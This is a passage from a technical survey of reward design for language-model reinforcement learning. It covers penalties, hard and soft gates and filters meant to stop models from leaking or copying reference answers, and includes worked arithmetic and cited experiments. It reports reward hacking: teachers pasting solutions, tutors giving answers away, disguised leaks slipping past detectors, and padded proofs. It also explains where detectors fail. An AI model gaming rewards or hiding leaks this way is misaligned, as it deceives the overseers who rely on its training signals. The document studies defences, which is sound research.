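Suppose the explanation for the pencil problem opens with "69". The teacher gives this token a probability of almost 1 because it is given the solution, while the student might give it 1%. The divergence is then about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. If "69" comes after "84 − 15 =", the student might give it 95%, and the divergence is only about 0.05. The penalty is therefore large when the number opens the explanation and very small when it ends a derivation. This is a clear improvement on subtracting what the explanation gives away, which penalised the number in both positions.

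The highest and lowest values guard against padding, which can hide a bad token in an average just as it can hide a bad step. In a 200-token explanation, one token with a divergence of 4.6 adds only 0.023 to the average, but the highest value adds another 0.046 regardless of the explanation's length. The lowest log-probability in the student score keeps many easy parts of the solution from hiding a very hard one.

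Simple arithmetic suggests that this penalises wholesale copying heavily but a single leaked token only lightly. Suppose that the solution is the token "69", and that the student gives it a probability of 60% after an honest explanation and 99% after one with the number slipped in early. The leak raises the student score by about 0.51. Cetin and colleagues set λ to 3, so the penalty for the leak is about 14 if the explanation consists only of that token, but about 0.21 in an otherwise natural explanation of 200 tokens. In this example, leaking increases the total reward once the explanation is longer than about 38 tokens. The solutions in the actual training were much longer, and leaking one number would have made only a few of their tokens more likely, so the incentive to leak was probably smaller.

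Cetin and colleagues tested the design by training new teachers with parts of the reward removed. Each teacher explained the same 17,000 or so problems, and a new 7-billion-parameter student trained on the results:

| Student's training data | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 10.0% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 39.2% |
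| Teacher with the full reward | 23.3% | 82.8% | 42.4% | 49.5% |
| Teacher without the mismatch penalty | 6.7% | 63.8% | 31.8% | 34.1% |
| Teacher without the highest and lowest values | 23.3% | 79.0% | 40.0% | 47.4% |
| Edited traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 20.0% | 82.0% | 37.8% | 46.6% |

Without the mismatch penalty, the teacher learned to repeat the solution, and its explanations left the student worse than it had been before training. The AIME figures rest on only 30 questions, but the fall of 19 points on MATH-500 is too large to dismiss. In one example, a programming problem asks how many sheets of paper are needed to print N pages double-sided. The "explanation" is the solution pasted in, complete with its section headings and finished code. (The paper's example from the fully rewarded teacher is less informative, since it matches the DeepSeek-R1 trace for that problem word for word, perhaps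 because the teacher had practised on such traces before reinforcement learning.)

Removing the highest and lowest values made the explanations almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's and led the teacher to check the same formula repeatedly with small values of N, as one would expect from an average.

This strongly supports the view. Removing one term from the reward produced copying visible in the text, and the harm showed up when students had to solve new problems alone. With the term in place, a small teacher that could see every solution produced better training data than a far larger model. However, Cetin and colleagues did not count partial leaks in the explanations written under the full reward, and the training lasted only 125 steps.

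They also ranked explanations by reward and found a correlation above 0.89 between that ranking and the performance of students trained on the explanations. But, as in the test of RLPR's reward, the explanations came from a model that hadn't yet trained on the reward, so the correlation is limited evidence about hacking.

### Penalising a question that has become too easy

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) keeps an ordinary outcome reward and subtracts a penalty for leaks. Its query refiner has 4 billion parameters and rewrites questions for other models, called solvers. The refiner never sees the reference answer, but it can work out the answer for itself and put it in the rewritten question. The reward is:

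R = R_acc − λ × R_leak

R_acc is 1 if the solver answers correctly and 0 otherwise. To set R_leak, a judge model computes the perplexity of the reference answer given the original question and given the rewritten one. R_leak is 1 if the first perplexity is more than five times the second, and 0 otherwise. With λ set to 1, a rewritten question with a detected leak earns 0 even when the solver is right.

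The rule can catch paraphrased answers because it doesn't search for the answer's text. One problem asks how many real roots p(p(x)) = 0 has when p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1, and the answer is 7. Adding that the answer equals 2³ − 1 reduces the perplexity from 35.81 to 2.05, a ratio of 17.5, and spelling out "seven" gives a ratio of 32.6. Rewriting "What is 1+1?" as "Compute the sum of 1 and 1" gives a ratio of only 1.17, so the rule doesn't flag an easy question as a leak.

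However, the rule can't penalise leaks when the judge's original perplexity is below the threshold. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can't exceed the original perplexity. For "What is 1+1?" that was 1.26, so the refiner could write the answer in capital letters without a penalty. The same is true of many multiple-choice questions. A judge that spreads its probability evenly across four letters has a perplexity of 4, which is also below the threshold. This may have mattered little in training, which used mathematics problems from GSM8K and MATH, but it would matter a great deal if someone applied the rule to multiple-choice medical exams.

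The evidence that the penalty helped is fairly weak. Removing it lowered accuracy for all three solvers on both mathematics benchmarks, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered school-level problems, the weakest solver scored 45.3% with the original questions, 59.4% with a refiner trained without the penalty, and 61.6% with the full method. Without the penalty, validation accuracy also rose quickly and then declined late in training, which *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* attributes to reward hacking.

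Accuracy is an awkward measure of how well the penalty prevents leaks, because the solver's accuracy goes up if the refiner solves a test question and leaks the right answer. Finding out how many leaks the penalty prevented would require counting the leaks in the rewritten questions.

### Penalising answers that come too early

Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, penalised early answers in medical multiple-choice questions. Their models had to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another. In an example of the fault, a patient has had itchy, watery eyes for a week, and the whole of the model's "reasoning" is a sentence saying that ketotifen eye drops are the most appropriate treatment. The reward is:

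reward = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

Correctness is 1 for a right answer in the proper format, 0 for a wrong answer in the proper format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. For the early-answer penalty, a small language model converts the reasoning and stock phrases such as "the correct answer is" into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the reasoning is similar enough to any of the phrases, the penalty equals the similarity. The structure penalty applies when the model writes too many words before the opening reasoning tag, which breaks the instructions but isn't a leak.

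The models never had access to the reference answer, so answering early gained them nothing. Even a small penalty could therefore deter it, provided that real reasoning doesn't reduce accuracy.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two models with 3 billion parameters on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same source and 200 from another. Their hack rate is the share of responses that break either rule, measured with the same tests that set the penalties.

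| Model and test questions | Before training | Trained without the penalties | Trained with the penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, same source | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, other source | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2, same source | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2, other source | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The results for Qwen look impressive, but those for Llama are mixed, and its accuracy on the other source fell from 20% to 15% when the penalties were added. More importantly, a breakdown by type shows that there were hardly any early answers for the penalties to remove. The share of responses that broke the structure rule fell from 13% without the penalties to 2% with them, while the share that gave an early answer fell from at most 1% to 0%. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can teach a model to put its text in the right place, but it provides almost no evidence about leaked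 answers.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports a cruder penalty. The models had privileged information, such as the correct tool calls for a task, and lost 0.1 reward every time a message contained a word like "hint" or "secret". The penalty reduced the share of traces with such words, but not substantially, and the share still rose throughout training. Task performance stayed about the same. A keyword rule also detects only whether a model mentions having the information, not whether it uses it, so a larger penalty might have taught the models to stop mentioning it.

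### How large a penalty has to be

In the earlier example of four traces, a copied answer earned 0.99, an honest derivation earned 0.60, and the other two traces earned 0.30 and 0.05. Any penalty below 0.39 leaves the copy with the highest reward, even if the detector never misses a leak. A penalty just above 0.39 is still too small, because GRPO reinforces any trace that earns more than the group's average, and the copy still would. The table shows each trace's advantage under different penalties for the copy.

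| Penalty | Honest derivation | Partial derivation | Wrong derivation | Copied answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.33 | −0.53 | −1.24 | +1.44 |
| 0.3 | +0.75 | −0.43 | −1.42 | +1.11 |
| 0.5 | +1.15 | −0.29 | −1.49 | +0.62 |
| 1 | +1.52 | +0.27 | −0.77 | −1.02 |
| 5 | +0.72 | +0.57 | +0.43 | −1.72 |

With a penalty of 0.5, the honest derivation receives the highest reward, but the copy still has a positive advantage, so training makes copying more likely. The copy's advantage turns negative only when the penalty exceeds about 0.67.

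A penalty as large as 5 causes a different problem. It puts the copy's reward so far below the rest that even the wrong derivation gets a positive advantage, so training reinforces good and bad reasoning almost equally. The useful range of penalties has both a lower and an upper limit, and the range shifts as the model improves.

The gap in reward between copying and an honest trace also differs between problems. On a question so hard that an honest trace earns only 0.05, the gap is 0.94 instead of 0.39. A single penalty for the whole training set therefore has to be large enough for the hardest questions.

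Detectors make mistakes, too. If a detector catches a share d of the leaks and wrongly flags a share f of the honest traces, copying stops being the better choice on average only when:

penalty > 0.39 ÷ (d − f)

To make leaking unprofitable on average, the penalty must exceed 0.46 if the detector catches 87% of leaks and flags 3% of honest traces, or 1.3 if it catches 50% and flags 20%. Calculating on averages is too optimistic, because a leak that escapes detection still earns a reward of 0.99, and training reinforces whatever form that leak took.

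### When real help looks like a leak

A good hint makes the right answer more likely, so a rule that penalises large increases in likelihood can penalise the help that developers want. For an answer of one token, perplexity is 1 divided by the probability. If a hint on a hard question raises the probability of the answer from 5% to 60%, the perplexity falls from 20 to 1.67, a ratio of 12, so the query refiner's rule would count the hint as a leak. A mediocre hint that raises the probability only to 20% would pass, with a ratio of 4. On an easier question, where the answer already had a probability of 50%, even a hint that just states the answer would pass, because its ratio is about 2.

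This is less of a problem for the refiner than you might expect from these numbers, because the judge has to predict the answer without any working. A clearer question may help a solver that reasons for a page but hardly change the judge's guess, whereas a leaked answer changes it directly. In a test with planted leaks, a threshold of 4 caught 87.3% of them, and 96.7% of the rewrites it flagged did contain leaks. Raising the threshold to 10 reduced the share caught to 50.2%. The same rule would suit reasoning traces poorly, since a finished derivation is meant to make the answer obvious.

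Some of the refiner's rewrites are hard to classify as help or leaks. It turned a question asking for the sum of all multiples of 3 between 100 and 200 into one asking for the sum of an arithmetic series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and has a common difference of 3. In its rewrite of a computer science question about a faulty procedure, it explained the fault. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* presents these as useful strategies, but at least the second would probably count as a leak under Xia and colleagues' rules for hints, which exclude key intermediate steps.

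The teachers' mismatch penalty has a similar weakness. A student may assign a token low probability because it leaks the solution or because it begins a clever step that the student would never have produced, and the formula penalizes both. Cetin and colleagues acknowledge that explanations sometimes need hard steps, and they gave the highest divergence a small weight, but the penalty still discourages a teacher from using the ideas that a student most needs to learn.

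### Testing the student on a different problem

Tutoring is the most direct test of whether a better measurement is enough. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor through conversations with a simulated student. The student then attempted the same problem with the tutor's words still in view, so the tutor could most easily raise the student's score by giving away the answer. To counter this, they used an adjustable weight to balance the student's accuracy against teaching quality. As with any tuned penalty, the difficulty is that the weight has no obviously correct value.

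Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test instead. After the conversation, the student attempts a new problem that has the same structure but different numbers or a different story. The program also hides everything the tutor said and leaves only the student's own messages. The reward, before a small deduction for length, is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

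learning gain = (success rate after − success rate before) ÷ (1 − success rate before)

If the student solved the new problem 40% of the time before the conversation and 70% afterwards, the gain is 0.5, because the student made half of the possible improvement. If the student gets worse, the reward is the difference between the two rates. The program estimates both rates from 16 attempts by a frozen Llama model. The answer to the tutored problem doesn't help in this test because the new problem has a different answer and the tutor's explanation is no longer available to copy.

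Macina and colleagues trained a tutor on the student's learning gain alone, which is about as close as anyone has come to a reward that measures the right thing. The tutor still handed over the solution in 61% of conversations. The student's learning gain was about the same as under their full method, which withholds the reward when the tutor hands over the solution or makes a factual error.

The new test removed the reward advantage of telling the student the solution but didn't penalise it. Language models already tend to answer questions directly, and training won't discourage that habit if it earns as much reward as the alternative. Macina and colleagues write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". Telling may even have kept some of its advantage, since a student that repeats the tutor's steps in its own messages still has them during the test.

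## The case for gates that pay nothing when a condition fails

Macina and colleagues withhold the whole reward when their tutor hands over a solution. This rule is a *hard gate*, which gives no reward when its condition fails, whereas a *soft gate* gives a smaller reward.

A penalty is one term in a sum, so a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose the query refiner in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* had trained with a penalty of 0.2 instead of 1. A rewritten question that leaked the answer to the solver would have received a reward of 0.8, while one that didn't leak it but left the solver stuck would have received 0. Developers can raise the penalty, but they have to guess how much a leak might gain. With a hard gate they don't have to guess, because the gate removes the trace's entire reward, whatever its size.

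A gate has little advantage over a penalty when the reward has a known maximum. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a penalty of 1 does everything a gate does. Gates have a clearer advantage when the reward has several parts, or when developers can't tell in advance how much reward a leak will add.

### Leak gates and correctness gates

Papers use the word "gate" for two rules that do quite different things. A *leak gate* closes when the trace reveals the answer. A *correctness gate* closes when the final answer is wrong. The pencil problem, whose answer is 69, shows how far apart they are:

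| Trace | Leak gate | Correctness gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full working that ends in 69 | Open | Open |
| "69", copied from the reference answer | Closed | Open |
| Right method with a slip, ending in 79 | Open | Closed |

A correctness gate does not protect against copying, because a copied reference answer is correct. It can make copying more attractive, since any reward for good reasoning also depends on getting the answer right. It does prevent a model from earning reward for impressive reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. *H²R* (2026) uses a correctness gate, so the results of loosening it, covered in the next section, are weak evidence about leaked answers.

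A leak gate needs a definition of a leak, and definitions vary. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) checks hints with a judge model that is given the reference answer. The judge must flag a hint only if it states that answer or an equivalent value, and must allow methods and "partial setups". A hint that the seven boxes hold 84 pencils would pass, although it would probably break the rules of Xia and colleagues.

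### What a leak gate does to the four traces

In the running example, four traces earn 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.99, and the last is a copy. A leak gate that catches the copy sets its reward to 0, which changes the GRPO advantages as follows:

| Trace | Advantage without a gate | Advantage when the gate catches the copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest derivation | +0.33 | +1.52 |
| Partial derivation | −0.53 | +0.26 |
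| Wrong derivation | −1.24 | −0.79 |
| Copied answer | +1.44 | −1.00 |

With the gate, training reinforces the honest derivation most and makes copying less likely. The result would be the same whether the copy would have earned a reward of 10 or 1,000 without it.

If the gate misses the copy, the copy keeps its reward of 0.99 and its full advantage of +1.44. Suppose a second copy, with the number disguised, replaces the wrong derivation, and the gate catches only the plain copy. The advantages are then −1.29 for the plain copy, +0.35 for the honest derivation and +1.41 for the disguised copy. Training would teach the model to disguise its leaks, just as it can teach a model to write text that fools a judge.

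How good the detector must be depends on how hard the question is. If it catches a share d of leaks and never flags an honest trace, copying earns an average reward of 0.99 × (1 − d). To bring that below the honest derivation's 0.60, the gate must catch about 40% of leaks. On a question so hard that an honest trace earns only 0.05, it must catch about 95%. A large penalty has the advantage here, because it can make up for a poor detector by subtracting more reward for a caught leak than the leak would have gained.

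A gate that sets the reward to zero also works only if honest traces receive more than zero. With a logarithmic reward like LaTRO's, the honest derivation receives log 0.60, or about −0.51, and a perfect prediction receives 0. Setting the copy's reward to 0 would then give it the highest reward in the group. A gate on such a reward must assign a value lower than any honest trace is likely to receive.

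### Hints that reveal the answer

The leak gate in HiLL, Xia and colleagues' hint-writing system, gives a negative score instead of zero. HiLL trains a hint writer alongside the reasoner, the model that solves the problems. When all eight of the reasoner's rollouts on a question fail, the hint writer produces four hints. Any hint that leaks the answer or a key intermediate computation gets a fixed score of −0.2, as does any hint that breaks the format or makes the prompt too long. The system never tries these hints on the reasoner, so the reasoner doesn't learn from them.

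The negative score matters because a useless hint scores 0. If the gate also gave leaking hints 0, a group of three useless hints and one leaking hint would all have the same reward, and GRPO would get no training signal from them. With a score of −0.2, the leaking hint has an advantage of −1.73 and each useless hint has +0.58, so training still discourages leaks.

For every other hint, the reasoner makes eight new attempts with the hint added to the question, and the hint writer earns:

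reward = [1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸] × exp(−reliance ÷ 0.3)

Here p is the share of the new attempts that succeed. The first factor is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures. It is 0.66 when one attempt in eight succeeds, 0.99 when four do and 0 when all eight do. This weakens the incentive to leak even before the gate applies, because a hint gets no reward if it reveals the answer so plainly that the reasoner always succeeds. The leak with the highest reward would be one that the reasoner used about half the time.

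The second factor scores the hint for transfer to the question without the hint. *Reliance* measures how much more probable the correct attempts are with the hint than without it:

reliance = average of [log P(attempt | question, hint) − log P(attempt | question)] ÷ attempt length

A reliance of 0.1 per token multiplies the reward by 0.72, and a reliance of 0.3 multiplies it by 0.37. The program treats negative reliance as 0. Xia and colleagues left out introductory phrases such as "Here is a hint to help you" because these led the reasoner to write "Given the hint", a phrase it would be unlikely to write without a hint.

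The full system and a version trained without the transfer factor each produced a hint for a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines. The full system's hint suggests expressing the intersection in terms of a parameter and then eliminating the parameter. The other hint is longer, using 108 words to set up the coordinates and equations. The reasoner succeeded about one time in eight with the short hint and three in eight with the long one. On the first factor alone, the long hint would score 0.98 and the short hint 0.66. The long hint would score lower overall once its reliance exceeded the short hint's by about 0.12 per token.

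Xia and colleagues support this factor with a proof that the success rate without the hint is at least the rate with it, multiplied by exp(−reliance). If half the hinted attempts succeed and reliance is 2, the reasoner must be able to solve the question at least 6.8% of the time without the hint. However, the proof uses reliance summed over the whole attempt, whereas the reward uses the average per token. An average of 0.01 over 1,000 tokens hardly reduces the reward, but the sum is 10, which makes the guaranteed minimum success rate practically zero.

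The averaging also means the transfer factor can't replace the leak gate. If a leaked number raises the probability of one token from 1% to 99%, it adds less than 0.005 to the average over a 1,000-token attempt. The method therefore depends heavily on the gate, but Xia and colleagues don't explain how their program recognises a leak, and they didn't train a version without the gate.

One of their examples suggests that some hints still leak the answer. The problem gives a trapezoid with parallel sides of 33 and 21 and other sides of 10 and 14, and asks for the shorter diagonal. The hint, which they present as conceptual guidance, describes a triangle with sides 14, 12 and 10 and includes the phrase "a result just above 25". The diagonal is exactly 25. The hint also supplies a computed value, 12, which is the difference between the parallel sides, although the hint writer's instructions forbid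 specific numbers. Only about one attempt in eight succeeded with this hint, perhaps because "just above" is wrong.

Xia and colleagues tested the transfer factor on six mathematics benchmarks. A small Llama model averaged 21.9% with ordinary GRPO, 23.7% with hints scored without the factor and 24.6% with the full reward. A Qwen model averaged 41.1%, 42.7% and 44.2%. These gains are fairly small, especially as they tested checkpoints every 50 steps and reported the best one. The factor had a clearer effect on the hints. Without it, reliance on hints climbed steadily during training, and the hints were longer and contained more mathematics.

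### A corrector that knows the solution

In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) worked with models that use tools over many turns, for example to plan a driving route or help a phone company's customers. When all eight rollouts on a task fail, their system reruns the task and uses privileged information to repair mistakes along the way.

The same model plays three extra roles, each with its own prompt. A validator compares each step with the hidden criteria for success and flags steps likely to ruin the attempt. A corrector, which also has access to those criteria, rewrites the flagged step in the model's own style. A verifier then rejects the new version if it reveals hidden information, invents a tool result, calls a tool with the wrong inputs or makes no sense as a next step. After a rejection, the original step stays in place.

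Strictly speaking, this is a *filter*, which removes suspect text from the training data instead of changing its reward. Like a gate, it removes the benefit of a leak, because the model never trains on a rejected correction. The method also includes a correctness gate, since a repaired rollout replaces a failed one only if it completes the task.

In one example, Chen and colleagues removed the corrector's instruction to conceal what it knows. A customer in France couldn't send picture messages, and the model tried to reset the phone's network settings itself, which only the customer could do. The corrector rightly told the customer to reset the settings and then restart the phone. But it also called the customer John, a name the customer had never given, and its reasoning mentioned an internal line number and 15.1 GB of data use. The verifier rejected the reply for revealing these details.

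The verifier did not flag the repair itself, although both steps had been suggested by the validator, which had access to the list of required actions. For the customer-service tasks, the verifier's rule against leaks mainly covers words such as "ground truth" and phrasing that implies a hidden answer. Under the corrector's instructions, all reasoning likewise "must appear naturally derived" from the conversation. A correction can therefore pass even if the hidden criteria determined the action and the corrector made up the reasons afterwards. The verifier limits this by checking that the step is reasonable, but a reasonable step may not be the one best supported by the conversation.

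A further filter discards corrections that the model finds too improbable without the hidden information. It resembles the mismatch penalty in Reinforcement Learning Teachers and has the same problem, which is that an average can hide a single improbable token. The filter allows a perplexity of up to 5, but a leaked name with a probability of one in 10,000 would raise the perplexity of a 100-token correction only from 2 to about 2.2.

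Despite these gaps, the method worked well when the trained model had to act without any hidden information:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Route planning, success rate | Phone support, success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.7% | 36.8% |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 36.8% |
| Full intervention method | 57.3% | 61.4% |
| Without the verifier | 26.0% | 38.6% |

Without the verifier, the corrections did more harm than good on route planning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to corrections that were "frequently leak-contaminated or otherwise unlearnable", but the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from leaks, because the verifier also screens out invented results and bad tool calls. On the phone-support tasks, it rejected 41% of corrections, a figure that includes rejections for any reason.

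### Gates for answers that a program can't check

A correctness gate is harder to build when the answer is a rewritten paragraph or medical advice. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a likelihood reward for such tasks and adds a gate based on a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer.

Their reward is meant to fix a problem with averaging over long reference answers. Most words in a reference paragraph are about equally probable whatever the trace contains, and only a few, often 2–3% of the tokens, depend on the reasoning. In one example, the task was to revise a paragraph in response to reviewers' comments. A plain average ranked a trace that gave up above one that had understood what to change, because the better trace made a single section number less probable. Xu and colleagues therefore give more weight to tokens whose probability varies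 between rollouts:

reward = sum over tokens of (weight × probability of the token)

weight ∝ exp(ω × standard deviation of the token's probability across rollouts)

They also limit each probability to between roughly 0.05 and 0.85, so that small changes at the extremes don't count. The reweighting is fairly mild. With ω at 2, the highest value they used, a token whose probability varies as much as possible gets about 2.7 times the weight of one that never varies.

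This reward still only ranks rollouts against one another, so if all the answers in a group are bad, GRPO reinforces the least bad ones, or whichever happen to score highest. On the revision task, the model eventually stopped changing the paragraphs but kept earning high rewards.

The gate is meant to stop updates from groups like these. For each question, the model writes up to ten yes-or-no criteria from the reference answer and checks that the reference satisfies them. It then judges the final answers of its 16 rollouts. At least one rollout must meet each criterion, and the four with the highest rewards must each meet at least 60% of the criteria. If either condition fails, the program discards the whole group, though the question comes up again later in training.

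This is a loose correctness gate because it checks only final answers, so it would not catch a leak in the trace. The model doesn't see the reference answer while writing, but it could guess well, justify the guess afterwards and still pass. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour a flawed trace that happens to make the reference answer more probable.

They measured how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to those of the same model before training, so 50% means no improvement:

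| Reward | Paragraph revision | Medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token-weighted reward alone | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| With rubric scores added to the reward | 54.6% | 52.1% |
| With the rubric as a gate | 61.6% | 56.1% |
| With the gate and a filter for uninformative questions | 63.7% | 57.6% |

Adding the rubric scores to the reward made the model worse than leaving them out, and the model again stopped revising paragraphs. Xu and colleagues explain that an empty answer with a high likelihood reward could still score higher overall. This is the best direct evidence here that a gate can work where adding the scores fails, but the two versions may differ in more than how they use the scores. Xu and colleagues describe the judgements as identical in both, yet the version that adds the scores uses graded criteria, while the gate uses yes-or-no criteria.

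On a third task, reviewing legal contracts, the gate raised the score only from 80.6 to 80.8. Xu and colleagues attribute the small gain to the structured format of the answers, which made comprehensive criteria hard to write. Training with the complete method still raised the share of criteria the model met on new paragraph-revision questions from 46.2% to 81.4%.

### Rewarding good behaviour only when the answer is right

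*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a soft correctness gate for a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. The main reward was *F1*, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. The model also gained reward for basing its answer on the documents it found, and lost reward for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed tool calls.

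At first, Verma simply added these parts together. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training reward climbed to about 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers on separate questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but training collapsed again. Verma concluded that the model was collecting the rewards for good behaviour without getting the answers right, and changed the formula to:

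reward = F1 + F1 × sigmoid(F1) × behaviour score

The gate multiplies the behaviour score by F1 and by the sigmoid of F1, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−F1), which rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as F1 rises from 0 to 1. An answer with an F1 of 0 therefore earns nothing for behaviour. An F1 of 0.1 earns 5% of the behaviour score, an F1 of 0.5 earns 31%, and a perfect answer earns 73%. With a behaviour score of 0.4, a completely wrong answer earned a total of 0.4 when the two scores were added. With the gate, it earns 0 and a perfect answer earns 1.29.

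The gate switches off penalties as well as rewards. A wrong answer after 20 searches gets the same 0 as a wrong answer after one, so the penalty for excessive searching applies only when the answer is at least partly right. Developers who use this gate still have to keep the penalties small, because a perfect answer gets a lower score than a wrong one if the penalties exceed the reward for using the documents by more than about 1.37.

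Verma prefers a smooth gate to a hard one that jumps from 0 to 1, partly because a smooth gate keeps the reward differentiable. That doesn't matter for GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. Verma's better reason is that a smooth gate can distinguish between two nearly correct answers, one based on the documents and one guessed, whereas a hard gate would give neither any credit for behaviour.

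The missing gate was probably not the only cause of the earlier collapse. In a later comparison, a version with a plain sum instead of a gate survived training, though it performed worse than the gated version. Verma concludes from the comparison that gating does more to improve the quality of training than to prevent collapse.

Verma also warns that a model has nothing to learn from if the gate almost never opens. If F1 is close to 0 on nearly every rollout, the rewards for behaviour vanish, along with the differences in reward between rollouts that GRPO needs. Verma suggests training the model on examples first, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions. A hard correctness gate is especially prone to this problem because most groups contain no correct answer on the hardest questions.

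A leak gate can get stuck in the same way if the model leaks almost every time. When 95% of traces are leaks and the gate catches them all, 44% of groups of 16 contain only leaks, so the model learns nothing from those groups, not even to stop leaking. But the model can recover more easily than it can with a correctness gate. In a group with 15 caught leaks and one honest trace that earns 0.60, the honest trace has an advantage of +3.87. To produce such a trace, the model only has to attempt a derivation, even an incomplete one, whereas it has to solve the problem to open a correctness gate.

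## How much hacking appears when a gate is removed or softened

A hard gate prevents the model from learning anything from a trace that fails the test, so developers have a reason to soften it or leave it out. Experiments on how much extra hacking this causes use different gates and different definitions of hacking. The clearest evidence about leaked answers comes from two studies of tutors. Removing the defence made leaks far more common in both studies, but in one, a large penalty worked about as well as a hard gate.

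### A correctness gate for proofs

*H²R* compares hard, soft and missing gates on mathematical proofs. Each problem has three parts that build on one another. One problem defines a sequence of points on an 8 × 8 grid in which each point differs from the previous one by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in the other. The first part gives the starting point (3, 3) and asks for the next point. The last part asks for a proof that no such sequence can contain all 64 points.

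During training, the model sees solutions to the first two parts as hints while it attempts the third. It gets no hints in the test. OpenAI's o3-mini judges whether the proof is correct and gives the reasoning a process score, p, from 1 to 5. The reward for a correct proof is:

reward = 0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p ÷ 4)

A wrong proof earns 0. A correct one earns 0.7 with the lowest process score and 1 with a score of 4 or 5.

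The gate is there because the last part of the question usually states the claim to be proved, so a model could copy that claim as its conclusion and put invalid steps before it. If the steps read well, they might get a decent process score. This isn't quite the same as leaking a reference answer, because the question openly states the conclusion and the model has to supply the derivation.

*H²R* tested three versions of the reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using human-written solutions as hints:

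| Gate | Accuracy | Problems solved, out of 46 | Average process score | "Reward-hacking rate" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard | 45.65% | 21 | 3.89 | 0.0% |
| Soft | 41.30% | 19 | 3.45 | 18.7% |
| None | 39.13% | 18 | 3.21 | 34.2% |

The accuracy figures are weak evidence for the hard gate. The dataset has only 151 problems, 105 for training and 46 for testing, so the gap between a hard gate and no gate is three problems. Repeated runs can differ by more than that. Three runs of the baseline without hints solved 11, 15 and 16 problems, although three with the hard gate solved 20, 21 and 22. The hard gate's constants, 0.6 and 4, were also the best of nine combinations. The other eight, all with the hard gate, averaged 41.6%, almost the same as the soft gate, and the worst scored 39.37%, almost the same as no gate. The hints made a bigger difference than the gate, since the model solved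 14 problems on average when it trained without them.

The "reward-hacking rate" is the share of incorrect responses with a process score of at least 3. The judge's instructions cap the score of an incorrect response at 3, so the rate measures how many incorrect responses got the highest score available to them. It doesn't measure how many copied the claim, since a genuine attempt with a slip near the end might well deserve a 3.

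The gate sets the reward of a wrong proof to 0 but doesn't change its process score. The judge could still give many wrong proofs a 3, so the definition of the gate doesn't guarantee the 0.0% figure. If the figure instead counts wrong proofs that *earned reward* for a high score, a hard gate makes it 0 whatever the model writes.

The averages in the table rule out the literal reading, at least for the test responses. If all 21 correct proofs scored 5 and no wrong proof scored more than 2, the average would be at most 3.37, well below the reported 3.89. To reach 3.89, at least 96% of the wrong proofs would have to score 3. The soft gate's figures conflict too, since a rate of 18.7% allows an average of at most 3.35, but the reported average is 3.45. Perhaps the rates come from training rollouts and the averages from the test. Either way, the 0.0% is not good evidence that the hard gate stopped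 the model from padding its proofs.

The gate affects training only when both proofs are wrong. The model wrote only two rollouts per question, so GRPO gives the one with the higher reward an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. Without a gate, a wrong proof can earn at most 0.3 and a correct one earns at least 0.7, so a correct proof beats a wrong one with or without the gate. When both proofs are wrong, the gate gives both a reward of 0, and the model learns nothing from them. Without the gate, training reinforces whichever wrong proof has the higher process score. That could teach the model to pad its proofs, but it could also teach it to get further before going wrong.

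Pairs in which both attempts fail are common, making up 64% of all pairs if each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success. A soft gate that only shrinks the reward for wrong proofs would give every rollout the same advantage as no gate, so the one-problem difference between those two versions is probably due to chance.

The gate also depends on o3-mini to judge whether a proof is correct. If padding leads o3-mini to mark a wrong proof correct, the proof passes the gate and the model receives a reward of at least 0.7. Two people with graduate training in mathematics agreed with o3-mini on 19 of 20 randomly chosen verdicts. But those verdicts came from the study's comparison of different hints, not its comparison of gates, and a model trained without a gate may write more persuasive wrong proofs.

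### Counting the solutions that tutors give away

The tutoring experiments measure leaks more directly. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor on conversations with a simulated student. Judge models checked each conversation for leaked answers and for helpfulness. The tutor's reward was the student's success rate, minus a penalty λ if any check failed. In the hard version, a failed check replaced the reward with −1. A model from a different family then counted how often the tutor gave away the solution on 500 new problems.

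| Training | Conversations with a leaked solution | Rise in student's success rate (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29.3% | 11.3 |
| No penalty | 89.5% | 36.2 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 25.1% | 30.9 |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 10.6% | 25.3 |
| Penalty of 1 | 18.4% | 24.7 |
| Penalty of 1.25 | 15.1% | 29.1 |
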